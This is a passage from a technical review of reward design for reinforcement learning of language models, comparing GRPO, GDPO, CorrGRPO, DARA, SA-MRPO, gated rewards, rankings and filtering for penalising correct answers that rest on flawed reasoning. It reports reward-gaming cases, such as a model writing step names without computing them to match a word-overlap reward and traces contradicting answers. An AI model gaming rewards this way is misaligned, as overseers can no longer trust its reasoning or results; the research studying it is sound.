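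Judges can also be too lenient when the final answer is right. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes a student's solution that reached the correct area but left out several required arguments. An expert gave it 9 points out of 14, while Gemini gave it full marks. An audit that used a judge like this would miss many lucky answers.

The strictest standard is to grade every solution as a full proof. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites a study in which Mahdavi and colleagues graded solutions this way by hand for 455 problems proposed for the International Mathematical Olympiad. When OpenAI's o1 had the right final answer, its solution was fully correct only 12.5% of the time, compared with 14.3% for o3-mini and 0% for o1-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0. These models are now old, and an answer with an incomplete proof is not necessarily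 a guess, because the model may have found it by a sensible method and failed to prove that no other answer is possible.

The measured rate of flawed reasoning depends on whether harmless slips count, especially in long traces. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) reports an audit of 1,768 correct rollouts from a model trained on logic problems with an answer-only reward. The traces contained about 50 statements each, and 5.4% of the statements did not follow logically. With an average of 2.7 bad statements per trace, a judge that rejected any trace with an error could have rejected most of them. But in 89.4% of the rollouts, the final answer followed from what the model had already established, which puts the lucky share at 10.6%. The lucky share was 2.3% for a model trained to imitate correct proofs. Answer-only training had produced mostly sound reasoning here, but a reasoning reward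 still had room to improve it.

A better audit separates errors that the answer depends on from other errors. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) does this with four labels: fully valid, flawed in ways that do not affect the argument, wrong in ways that affect the argument, and unsure. Two leading models separately labeled 239 AIME solutions with correct answers and agreed on 228, so the distinction seems clear enough for judges to use.

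### Rates by task

The low rates of flawed reasoning behind correct answers on textbook problems and MATH-500 favour answer-only training, at least with capable models. The higher rates for security verdicts and comparisons of two responses favour checking the reasoning as well. Hard problems with open answers fall somewhere between, and the judges' reliability is least certain there. All of these audits cover test questions, so a developer would still need to measure how often correct answers rest on flawed reasoning in the training questions.

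The table gives the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning under each definition.

| Task and source | Models | What counts as flawed | Judge | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard science and mathematics (Ren and colleagues) | Eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | A shortcut replaces an essential step | Panel of three models | 8.2% to 44.1% |
| Flaws in Python projects (Sun and Meng) | GPT-5.2, GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 | The explanation does not match the documented flaw | GPT-4.1 | 32.1%, 45.8%, 55.0% with project access |
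| Vulnerability reports (Lu and colleagues) | Ten models, from Llama 3.2 3B to Grok-4 | Wrong root cause | GPT-5 | 30.3% |
| Choosing the better response (*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 7B model | Reasons differ from a human reviewer's | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.1%, 33.6%, 44.2% |
| MATH-500 (*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*) | Several models | Invalid solution | Gemini 2.5 Pro | "Extremely low" |
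| Logic problems (*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*) | A model trained on answers alone | The answer does not follow from earlier statements | Audit of each statement | 10.6% |
| Olympiad problems (Mahdavi and colleagues, cited in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*) | o3-mini, o1 and three other older models | Anything short of a fully correct solution | People | 85.7%, 87.5%, 100% for the other three |

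## Why one reward term can drown out the others

If a quarter of a model's correct answers rest on flawed reasoning, a developer has good reason to add a reasoning term to the reward, and then has to choose its weight. The weights alone don't determine how much each term affects training, because GRPO learns only from differences between rollouts for the same question. VulAgentRL's reward gives the verdict a weight of 0.6 and the evidence a weight of 0.2, but in training the verdict may count far more than three times as much as the evidence, or not at all.

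### What a weight leaves out

With a weighted sum, a rollout's advantage is

A = [w₁(r₁ − mean r₁) + w₂(r₂ − mean r₂) + …] / σ,

where r₁ and r₂ are its scores on the separate terms and σ is the standard deviation of the total reward in the group. Each term enters only through its distance from the group's average. If all eight rollouts cite the right passages, the location term adds zero to every advantage, whether its weight is 0.2 or 200.

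When a term does vary, its influence depends on its weight multiplied by its spread. Suppose half of the eight answers are right, and a judge model gives half of the traces 0.7 and the other half 0.8. The answer score then has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the judge's score has one of 0.05, so the judge's score would need ten times the weight to have the same influence.

Correlation between terms also affects how much each one contributes. Three uncorrelated terms with equal weights and equal spreads each supply a third of the total's variance. If two of them always agree, perhaps because two of the judge's questions measure the same thing, those two together supply 80% and the third supplies 20%. Terms that disagree can cancel out. If four rollouts have right answers with unsupported reasoning, and the other four have wrong answers with well-supported reasoning, all eight totals are equal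 and the model learns nothing from the group.

When only one term varies in a group, dividing by σ cancels that term's weight, which appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Suppose four rollouts all have the right answer and the judge scores their traces 0.80, 0.80, 0.82 and 0.82. Their advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1 whether the judge's weight is 0.05 or 5. The difference of 0.02 may be only noise in the judge's scoring, but it produces as strong an update as the difference between right and wrong answers would.

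### Normalising each reward separately

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes another loss of information. Suppose a model makes two attempts at each question, and each attempt can earn 1 for the answer and 1 for the evidence. On one question, the first attempt gets nothing right and the second gets only the answer right, so the totals are (0, 1). On another, the first attempt again gets nothing right but the second gets both right, so the totals are (0, 2). GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is twice as large for the second pair, so both pairs get the same advantages, (−0.71, +0.71), and the attempt that got both right is rewarded no more than the one that got only the answer right.

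Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), normalises each reward before adding:

A_k = (r_k − mean r_k) / standard deviation of r_k

A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …

The first pair still gets (−0.71, +0.71), but the second now gets (−1.41, +1.41). A last step subtracts the mean of A over the whole batch of questions and divides by its standard deviation, which stops the advantages from growing as developers add rewards.

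GDPO also changes the balance within a group. On the train question, the ordinary sum of answer and trace scores gave the sound derivation an advantage of +2.33 and the lucky guess +0.90. GDPO gives them +4.38 and +1.35 before the batch step, so the sound derivation's advantage rises from 2.6 to 3.2 times the lucky guess's. GDPO gives more credit to the rarer achievement, but it still reinforces the lucky guess.

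GDPO can still fail to distinguish rollouts with different scores. If three rollouts score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, the advantages for each reward are non-zero, but with equal weights they cancel exactly when added. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO gives non-zero advantages in this case, but with equal weights that is true only before the two sets are added. GDPO can also amplify noise in a judge's scores. It rescales those scores in every group where they vary, including groups with both right and wrong answers, so a spread of 0.02 becomes as large as the spread between right and wrong answers.

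The experiments rewarded correctness, format, length and code that runs without errors. On a tool-calling task, Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with GRPO and five times with GDPO. Average accuracy was 30.2% with GRPO and 32.8% with GDPO, and the share of correctly formatted responses was 76.3% and 80.7%. When they ran GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, accuracy was 29.3% but correct formatting fell to 0%. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so without the division, groups of responses that differed only in format probably had too little influence on training.

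The mathematics experiment combined a reward for the right answer with a reward for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows the results on AIME 2024.

| Model | Accuracy, untrained | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO | Too long, untrained | Too long, GRPO | Too long, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
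| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO beat GRPO on both measures, but all the trained models were less accurate on this exam than before training. In the smallest model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps under both methods while correctness fell. Writing less is much easier than solving a competition problem, and the length reward improved first at the expense of correctness.

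Lowering the weight of the easy term, length, had surprisingly little effect. Liu and colleagues kept the correctness weight at 1 and reduced the length weight in the 7-billion-parameter model from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5. The share of overlong AIME responses changed by less than half a percentage point under GRPO and by at most 1.3 points under GDPO. Only at a weight of 0.25 did the model clearly exceed the limit more often. In groups where only length varies, GRPO's normalisation cancels the weight, which may partly explain its result. This cannot explain the GDPO result, because GDPO applies the weights after normalising. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model tends to optimise an easy reward almost regardless of its weight, and they got better control by giving the length reward only for correct answers.

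### When a large scale sets the denominator

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, look at the denominator of the GRPO formula. The variance of a total is the sum of the covariances of all pairs of terms, including each term paired with itself:

Var(R) = Σ_k Σ_m Cov(r_k, r_m),

where the r's already include their weights. A term on a large scale can therefore dominate it. In their example with three rewards, the first two are almost perfectly correlated, at 0.98, and the third is nearly unrelated to either. But the third has a variance of 14.17 out of a total of 15.55, so it supplies 91% of the sum and the close relationship between the other two barely registers.

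CorrGRPO replaces each covariance with a correlation, ρ, which does not depend on scale:

A = (R − mean R) / √(Σ_k Σ_m ρ_km).

In the example, the denominator falls from 3.94 to 2.32, so every advantage in the group grows by a factor of 1.7, but the ratios between the advantages stay the same. As Hu and colleagues acknowledge, CorrGRPO only changes how strongly each group counts relative to other groups. The large third reward still determines which of the four rollouts training reinforces, so CorrGRPO does not stop a large term from outweighing a small one within a group.

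It does restore the meaning of a weight when only one term varies, because the denominator is then 1. At a weight of 0.05, the four right answers with judge scores of 0.80 and 0.82 would get advantages of ±0.0005 instead of ±1. This protects well against a noisy judge, but the model would learn very little from a useful reasoning term with a small weight in groups where every answer is right.

Hu and colleagues trained coding models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters with seven rewards, including whether the program runs, whether it passes every test and how closely its structure resembles a reference solution. Across four benchmarks, average accuracy was 0.8 to 4.2 points higher with the correlation rule than with GRPO. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 51.5% with the rule, compared with 47.3% with GRPO and 48.9% with GDPO. Using the rule inside GDPO gave 48.2%, lower than either method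 alone.

The results were more mixed for agents that had to complete tasks while resisting malicious instructions hidden in tool output. On the benchmark used for training, a joint score for usefulness and security rose from 60.1% to 89.6% in a 3-billion-parameter model but fell from 80.3% to 79.6% in an 8-billion-parameter one.

### Rewards that rarely vary

GDPO gives every reward the same spread in each group where it varies. Over a whole batch, though, a reward that varies in few groups still has little influence. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, measure this with *advantage energy*, the sum of a reward's squared advantages over the batch. With B questions and G rollouts per question, GDPO gives reward k an energy of

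E_k = B × π_k × (G − 1),

where π_k is the share of groups in which the reward varies. If a rollout earns a yes-or-no reward with probability p, that share is 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. With eight rollouts, a reward that half of them earn varies in 99% of groups. One that 99% of them earn varies in only 8%, so it has about a thirteenth of the energy.

Their correction, Density-Aware Reward Aggregation (DARA), multiplies each reward's advantages by

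min(5, √(π_max / π_k)),

where π_max belongs to the reward that varies most often. In the example the rarely varying reward gets a weight of 3.6, which makes the two energies equal. A reward that does not vary anywhere in the batch gets no boost. One version of DARA applies the weight to all advantages and another only to positive ones, which avoids pushing harder against, say, a correct answer that runs too long.

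On the mathematics task with a length limit, Zheng and colleagues counted the training steps until 99% of responses stayed within the limit. A 7-billion-parameter model needed 142 steps with GDPO and 50 or 56 with the two versions of DARA. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the figures were 111, 59 and 66. After 50 steps, however, the DARA version that strengthens all advantages was less accurate than GDPO in two of three models, while the version that strengthens only positive ones was more accurate in two of three. Compared with the changing weight, a fixed weight of 5 on length made responses slightly shorter but reduced accuracy by about a point.

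They also tested directly whether a new reward drowns out an old one. They took the tool-calling task, which already had rewards for correctness and format, and added a third for keeping the reasoning to 16 words. Under GDPO, correct formatting fell from 97.1% to 94.4%. Under the version of DARA that strengthens all advantages, it fell from 97.6% to 97.4%.

Generating more rollouts per question also helps, because each group is more likely to include a rare success or failure. If 5% of rollouts earn a reward, that reward varies within 19% of groups of four rollouts and 56% of groups of sixteen. When Zheng and colleagues made the groups larger but kept the total number of responses fixed, the models learned the format sooner.

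### Rewards the model has nearly mastered

A reward can vary rarely because the model almost never earns it or because the model almost always does. DARA treats both cases alike. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, argue that a nearly mastered reward should count *less*, leaving more of the update for whatever the model still does badly. Their method, SA-MRPO, normalises each reward separately, as GDPO does, and then changes its weight to

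w_k(1 − s_k)^γ.

Here s_k is the average score in the batch, rescaled so that 0 is the lowest possible score and 1 the highest. The exponent γ controls how sharply the weight falls as s_k approaches 1, and γ = 0 gives GDPO.

The two corrections have opposite effects on the same reward. The table describes an assumed case with eight rollouts per question, in which half of the answers are right, 99% of responses meet the length limit and all questions are equally hard.

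| Method | Weight of length relative to answers | Energy of length relative to answers |
|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 1 | 8% |
| DARA | 3.6 | 100% |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.02% |

The better choice depends on how much the last 1% of failures matters. DARA's emphasis makes sense if a badly formatted response crashes the software that reads it, but letting the few remaining violations compete with correctness is wasteful when the length limit is only a preference. Both methods increase the weight of a reward that only 2% of rollouts earn, relative to the answer reward.

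SA-MRPO has an interesting consequence for lucky guesses. Suppose a rollout's right answer gives it +1 on the answer term and its poor reasoning gives it −0.8 on a faithfulness term. With equal weights the total is +0.2, so training reinforces the guess. Wang and colleagues show that reweighting reverses the sign of such a total once γ passes

γ* = ln(a/c) / ln(b₂/b₁),

where a and c are the sizes of the positive and negative parts, and b₁ and b₂ are the room for improvement, 1 − s, on the two terms. If the model already earns 90% of the answer reward but only 40% of the faithfulness reward, γ* is ln(1.25)/ln(6) ≈ 0.12. At γ = 0.75 the total is about −0.37, and training discourages the lucky guess. Nobody has tested this case, since the experiments used rewards for correctness, length, format and code that runs.

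The formula also treats a low score as a sign that the model can still improve. If a faithfulness term averages 0.5 because the judge is erratic, the term keeps a large weight throughout training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the calculated room for improvement may differ from what training can achieve.

In single training runs on mathematics, SA-MRPO was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, but more of its responses exceeded the length limit in 10 of them. A better test trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for correctness and brevity, with two or three runs per method. The rival method SAW weights each reward by how much it varies across the batch relative to its average.

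| Training | Average accuracy on four benchmarks | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| SAW | 47.4% | 855 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | 49.9% | 856 |

The drop from 47.8% to 33.2% shows how badly an easy term can crowd out a hard one in an ordinary GRPO sum. SA-MRPO avoided that loss, but its lead over SAW is small compared with the standard deviation between runs, which was about two points for each method.

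GDPO's advantage over GRPO varies from study to study. It is more than nine points in this table and clear in the tool-calling tests by Zheng and colleagues. In the coding tests by Hu and colleagues, the two methods differed by no more than 0.2 points in the three smaller models. In the mathematics tests by Zheng and colleagues, GRPO was slightly more accurate than GDPO in all three models after 50 steps, though more of its responses were too long. Separate normalisation seems to help most when one reward is much easier than another, but it doesn't guarantee better answers.

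### What happened when researchers changed the weights

Two small studies varied the weight of a reward term for reasoning or honesty. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model, on primary-school word problems. The process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched calculations in a reference solution, with a penalty for traces more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. The answer reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

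| Process weight | Answer weight | Accuracy | Valid traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.7% | 22% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.1% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.4% | Not measured |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.3% | Not measured |
| 0 | 1 | 53.8% | 40% |

A process weight of 0.1 gave lower accuracy than no process reward, while a weight of 0.5 gave higher accuracy. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the dip at 0.1 arose because the two signals conflicted. Weight cancellation may also have contributed. When the answers in a group of five rollouts were all right or all wrong, the process reward alone set the update at full strength, so this run was less like answer-only training than one would expect from its weights. But each setting had only one run, so the dip could be due to chance.

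Process-only training produced the fewest valid traces and the largest departures from the reference length, although the paper's abstract says it led to more valid steps and trace lengths closer to the reference. The process-only traces often contained contradictions and repeated steps, which a reward for matching individual calculations does little to prevent. With an answer weight of just 0.1, GPT-4o judged the traces valid on 27 of 45 questions (60%), compared with 10 (22%) under process-only training. These counts include traces with wrong answers, so they do not measure how many right answers were lucky.

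The other study concerns a different kind of faithfulness, which is whether the confidence a model states matches its internal confidence. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. They estimated internal confidence from how consistently a model repeats a claim when it answers the same question again. In preliminary runs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they varied the weight on faithfulness and kept the other weights fixed. Those weights were 3 for each of two format terms, 1 for accuracy and 1 for how well confidence matched correctness.

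| Faithfulness weight | Faithfulness score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 36% |
| 8 | 0.52 | 36% |
| 12 | 0.65 | 39% |
| 25 | 0.57 | 32% |

The faithfulness reward worked best at a weight of 12. Both lower and much higher weights did worse, even on the behaviour it rewards. Accuracy has a weight of only 1, but the faithfulness reward varies little because it is 1 minus the squared gap between stated and internal confidence. A gap of 0.1 earns 0.99 and a gap of 0.3 earns 0.91. Multiplied by 12, the difference is 0.96, almost exactly what a right answer is worth. The stricter format term runs from −1 to 1 with a weight of 3, so a formatting mistake can lower the total reward by 6 points, more than any of these differences.

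When the researchers cut both format weights from 3 to 1, the faithfulness score fell from 0.65 to 0.49, which suggests that the format terms were not drowning out faithfulness. Removing the format terms altogether led to malformed responses with few confidence scores that anyone could evaluate. Other terms may depend on one with a large influence, so reducing it can hurt the term it appears to crowd out. These were preliminary runs on one model, so the exact optimum of 12 has no wider significance.

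### What a training team should log

The software has already calculated every score by the time it computes an advantage, so recording which term influences the advantage most takes almost no extra work. The most basic log records each term's standard deviation within each group, multiplied by the term's weight, and the share of groups in which the term varies at all. If a judge's score varies in every group but only by 0.02, the same trace needs to be scored twice as a check. If the two scores differ by as much, the term is mostly adding noise.

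Two reward terms with a correlation near 1 within groups reward nearly the same thing and may together outweigh a third. In code training, the correlation can also change by itself. Hu and colleagues trained a model with one reward for programs that run and another for programs that pass every test. The share that ran levelled off at 92% to 96% while the share that passed kept rising, and the two rewards became more closely correlated as more of the running programs also passed.

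For an ordinary GRPO sum, the variance identity gives each term's share of the advantage:

share_k = w_k Cov(r_k, R) / Var(R).

The shares add up to 100%. In the train example, where the answer and the valid trace have equal weights, their shares are 58% and 42%. A share can also be negative. Suppose two rollouts have right answers and faithfulness scores of 0.4, while two others have wrong answers and scores of 0.6. With equal weights, the answer's share is 125% and faithfulness's share is −25%. The update then favours the less faithful traces, even though faithfulness has a positive weight.

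With GDPO and its successors, the comparable figure is each term's advantage energy after weighting. Teams should track it throughout training because one term's energy can fall relative to another's while its stated weight stays the same, as happened to the length term in Zheng and colleagues' logs. Under GDPO's normalisation, that term had 31% to 46% of the correctness term's energy at step 40, but less than 4% later in training.

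An average over all groups can hide the cases that matter most for lucky guessing. Teams should also record the shares separately for groups where every answer is right, because in those groups only the reasoning and location terms can distinguish derived answers from guesses.

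## Sums, gates, thresholds and rankings compared

The formula that combines the reward terms also affects whether training reinforces a lucky right answer. In the earlier example of eight attempts at the train question, one attempt derived the answer, one guessed it and six were wrong. An answer-only reward gave both right answers an advantage of +1.73.

Suppose a judge gives the derivation a quality score of 1 and the other seven attempts 0, and the reward is the answer score plus half the quality score. The derivation then totals 1.5, the guess 1 and the rest 0. The advantage is +2.14 for the derivation and +1.24 for the guess, so training still reinforces the guess. A gate can instead multiply the two scores, so that a right answer gets no reward unless its reasoning is sound. The derivation's advantage is then +2.65 and the guess's is −0.38, the same as a wrong answer's.

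What the sum does to a guess depends on the rest of the group. With six derivations, one guess and one wrong answer, the average total is 1.25, so the guess falls below it and gets −0.5. In general, if the quality score has weight w, the guess gets a negative advantage only when

w × (number of derivations) > number of wrong answers.

In the first group, w would have to exceed 6, and at that weight a wrong answer with a high score from the judge would earn far more than a guess. So a sum with a sensible weight discourages guessing on questions the model mostly gets right but rewards it on hard questions, where a larger share of the correct answers are lucky.

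The gate, however, depends heavily on the judge. If the judge mistakes the guess for the derivation and vice versa, the gate gives the guess +2.65 and pushes the derivation down. The sum gives the guess +2.14 and the derivation +1.24, so the derivation still gains. If the judge rejects both, the gate gives all eight responses zero and the model learns nothing, while the sum still favours right answers over wrong ones.

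Now suppose one of the six wrong answers comes from a sound trace with a slip in its last line, and the judge gives that trace full marks for quality. The sum gives this near-miss +0.23, and the gate gives it −0.38. The gate can also be reversed, as in *VULPO*, which rewards an explanation only when the verdict is right. The near-miss then gets −0.56, but the guess still gets +1.24. The effect of a "gated" or "multiplicative" reward therefore depends on which term is conditional on the other.

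### Thresholds that raise the weights

Kancheti and colleagues compared a sum, a product and a third approach on questions about photographs. They had seen 1,000 steps of answer-only training raise the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 57.7% to 65.1%, but also raise the share of its traces that contradicted the final answer from 7.4% to 26.1%, about the same as TreeVGR's.

Faithful GRPO has three quality terms: answer consistency, visual grounding and box overlap. The first two count only when the answer is right, because otherwise the model could score well on both by giving wrong answers with consistent, well-grounded traces. The box term applies whether or not the answer is right, but only to questions with annotated boxes.

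Each term has a minimum average: 0.95 for consistency, 0.95 for grounding and 0.7 for boxes. After every batch, the software updates each term's weight λ:

λ ← λ + 0.05 × (τ − c),

where τ is the threshold and c is the term's average in the batch. Every weight starts at 1 and stays between 0 and 5. A term that misses its threshold gains weight, and one that exceeds it loses weight. The software normalises each term separately, as GDPO does, and adds the results:

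A = A_task + λ_C A_consistency + λ_S A_grounding + λ_B A_boxes.

The thresholds apply to averages, so no single rollout has to meet them. A right answer with a contradictory trace keeps its answer reward but misses the consistency reward, and it loses more as the weight on consistency rises. A guess can still pass if its trace describes the photograph accurately and ends in the guessed answer. A sound trace with a wrong answer gets no credit for consistency or grounding, though it can earn some for its boxes.

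| Reward | Accuracy | Traces that contradict the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and format only | 65.16% | 26.12% |
| Sum, with consistency and boxes | 64.97% | 4.22% |
| Product, with consistency and boxes | 63.47% | 19.61% |
| Thresholds, consistency only | 66.16% | 0.54% |
| Fixed weights, separate normalisation | 66.32% | 1.11% |
| Thresholds, all three terms | 67.16% | 1.73% |

The thresholds gave the best accuracy, but most of the gain came from normalisation. With the weights fixed at 1, separate normalisation gave 1.2 of the 2 points gained and slightly fewer contradictions. The weights also change slowly. When a term is ten points below its threshold, its weight rises by 0.005 per batch, so it takes 200 such batches to go from 1 to 2. The comparison with the sum is imperfect because neither the sum nor the product included the grounding term.

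The drop in contradictions is convincing because GPT-5.4 judged the final traces, while a different model supplied the training reward. Grounding improved from 72.7% to 86.0%. The accuracy gain is less convincing because more than half of it came from one of the seven benchmarks, MindCube, and accuracy fell on two others. A 3-billion-parameter model gained about one point. The original 7-billion-parameter model scored 64.17% when it answered without reasoning, so many of these questions evidently don't need a written trace.

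### Two products with different formulas

Barrios and Jin (2026), in *Beyond Final Answers*, favour multiplication. Their benchmark, CRYSTAL, has 6,372 questions about images, each with a list of reference reasoning steps that several models drafted and people checked. One question shows three games consoles and asks which is smallest. A model correctly picked the middle one but stated that it was larger than the others. Barrios and Jin gave this trace a Match F1 score of 0.15. Match F1 combines the share of the model's steps that match a reference step with the share of reference steps that the model covers.

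Their Causal Process Reward (CPR) is

R = 0.65 + 0.35F if the answer is right,

R = 0.3 × 0.35F if it is wrong,

where F is a cheaper version of Match F1 that compares words instead of meanings. They tested it on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The curriculum version first trains on answers and format alone, then switches to CPR, beginning with questions that have few reference steps.

| Training | Accuracy | Match F1 |
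|---|---|---|
| None | 39.85% | 0.480 |
| Answer and format | 44.30% | 0.429 |
| Sum of answer, format and steps | 44.92% | 0.426 |
| CPR | 41.40% | 0.633 |
| CPR with curriculum | 47.52% | 0.633 |

At first sight this contradicts the bad result for products in Faithful GRPO. The formulas that Kancheti and colleagues tested show why it may not. Their sum was

R = ⅓ R_answer + ⅓ (R_answer × R_consistency) + ⅓ (R_format × R_boxes),

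and their product was

R = ½ (R_answer × R_consistency) + ½ (R_format × R_boxes).

If an answer is right but its trace is contradictory and its boxes are useless, the sum gives it a third of a point and the product gives it nothing. CPR gives a right answer 0.65 even if none of its steps match. So although its developers call CPR multiplicative, it rewards a lucky answer much as the "additive" formula does. Both keep the answer's own reward the same whatever the reasoning, and they reward reasoning mainly when the answer is right.

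The formulas also differ in what a wrong answer can earn. Under the product, a wrong answer with perfect boxes earns ½, the same as a right answer with a consistent trace and useless boxes. Under the sum, those two earn ⅓ and ⅔. CPR never gives a wrong answer more than 0.105. The product that did badly therefore took the reward away from some right answers and gave a large reward to some wrong ones, which could well explain the lost accuracy.

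It does not explain why contradictions stayed at 19.61%. A contradiction lowers a right answer's reward by half a point under the product but only a third of a point under the sum, so the product should have discouraged contradictions more. Perhaps the box score interfered with this. It can take any value between 0 and 1, so it varies in most groups that have boxes, and it alone determines the update when no rollout is both right and consistent. But this explanation can't apply to the many training questions that had no boxes.

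CPR as trained may have been even further from a true product. The published settings list separate weights of 2 each for format, accuracy and the reasoning reward. If the software added these rewards, a correct answer with no matching steps earned 2 + 2 × 0.65 = 3.3 of the 4 points available apart from format.

The evidence for CPR is also weaker than the headline result suggests. Without the curriculum, CPR was 2.9 points less accurate than the answer-and-format reward, so the order of training may explain much of the gain, as it did for the search agent VERITAS. The sum in this experiment also rescaled the step score across each batch, while CPR did not. Barrios and Jin stress that the run with the sum broke down numerically by step 1,500, but the answer-and-format run broke down too, so adding a reasoning term can't have been the only cause.

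Because the training reward compares words, a model can earn it by naming the right operations without carrying them out. In one problem about a circle inside a rectangle, the untrained model worked out a width of 10, a length of 20 and an area of 200. After CPR training, it wrote steps such as finding the radius and the width but left out the numbers, and it answered 100. When Barrios and Jin raised the weight on the steps from 0.35 to 0.8 and cut the answer weight to match, accuracy on held-out questions fell from 82.7% to 74.8%, and Match F1 fell from 0.728 to 0.721.

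### Ranking the right answers against each other

A judge may find it easier to say which of two traces is better than to put a number on either. Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, built a reward on this idea. Their Groupwise Ranking Reward shows a judge all the right answers to a question together and asks it to rank them, with ties allowed. If n⁺ answers are right, each one scores

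s = (answers ranked below it + ½ × answers tied with it) / (n⁺ − 1).

The software subtracts the average of these scores from each score and adds the result to the answer reward. For the train question, the derivation scores 1 and the guess scores 0, so their total rewards are 1.5 and 0.5. The ranking shifts reward from lower-ranked right answers to higher-ranked ones without changing their combined reward, and no right answer can receive less than 0.5.

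Wrong answers never reach the judge, so a sound trace with a wrong answer gets the same zero as a nonsensical one. A lone right answer gets no ranking term either, because there is no other right answer to rank it against. If it is a guess, it keeps the full advantage of +2.65 that GRPO gives to one success in eight. Several guesses that tie also keep their full advantage. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which trains coding agents by comparing attempts that had the same test result, notes that rankings have this limitation because they lack an absolute scale of quality. It suggests combining them with a rubric, which has one. It also compares failed attempts with each other, so a careful failure can rank above a careless one.

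Jia and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions about images. Their main measure, reliability-conditioned accuracy, counts an answer only if it is right and its trace doesn't contradict it.

| Training reward | Accuracy | Right but contradictory | Reliability-conditioned accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 1.7% | 47.3% |
| Answer only | 53.6% | 6.2% | 47.4% |
| Plus a process reward model | 49.1% | 2.3% | 46.8% |
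| Plus a judge scoring each rollout alone | 53.8% | 1.5% | 52.3% |
| Plus ranking | 55.9% | 1.2% | 54.7% |

Answer-only training raised accuracy by 4.6 points, but contradictory traces offset nearly all of that gain. Training for too long caused some of this loss. Reliability-conditioned accuracy peaked at about 51.2% within the first 30 steps and then fell, so stopping early would have closed roughly half of the gap with ranking.

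A judge that scored each rollout alone also removed most of the contradictions. Ranking beat it by 2.4 points, 2.1 of which were ordinary accuracy. Some of that lead may come from the ranking's gate, which gives wrong answers nothing, rather than from comparing rollouts. The lone judge could give a wrong answer up to a full point, as much as the answer check gives a right one.

*From Absolute to Relative* (2026) gives another reason for doubt. It trained a model on mathematics with rankings that always place right answers above wrong ones. Average accuracy was 36.3% with ordinary GRPO, 38.0% with a trained ranking model, and 37.5% when the order among right answers and among wrong ones was random. So most of the accuracy gain did not depend on judging the reasoning. Jia and colleagues report no such control, but a random order could hardly have produced their drop in contradictions.

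Their judge also receives the text but not the image, so it can detect a gap in the logic, but a guess that confidently misdescribes the image might still rank first.

### Dropping suspicious rollouts

A developer who distrusts a grader can use it to choose training examples and keep it out of the reward. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) do this with the Process Consistency Filter (PROF), described in *Beyond Correctness*, which shares its main title with the VERITAS paper. The model generates more rollouts than it needs, and a process reward model scores every step. PROF keeps the right answers with the highest average step scores. One version keeps a random selection of the wrong answers, and the other keeps those with the lowest scores. PROF keeps the numbers of right and wrong answers as equal as possible, then trains with ordinary answer-only GRPO.

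PROF either drops a lucky answer, so that it has no effect on the model, or keeps it and counts it in full. Suppose PROF keeps four of the eight train rollouts. It needs two right answers to balance the group, and the group has only two, so it has to keep the guess. In the group with six derivations, it keeps three right answers and can drop the guess. PROF therefore fails on the hard question, as a sum does. It also gives the model no signal about reasoning when all eight answers are right, because the four it keeps have equal rewards.

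The second version of PROF tends to drop a sound trace with a wrong answer, so the trace isn't penalized. The first version treats it like any other trace with a wrong answer.

In 2,000 samples from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, Claude judged 26.28% of the correct responses flawed. When PROF discarded the lower-scoring half of the correct responses, it removed 65.88% of the flawed ones, compared with the roughly 50% that discarding half at random would remove. About 18% of the responses it kept were still flawed, and roughly two thirds of the correct responses it discarded were sound.

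| Model | GRPO | Blended sum | PROF, wrong answers at random | PROF, lowest-scoring wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen, 7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama, 3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

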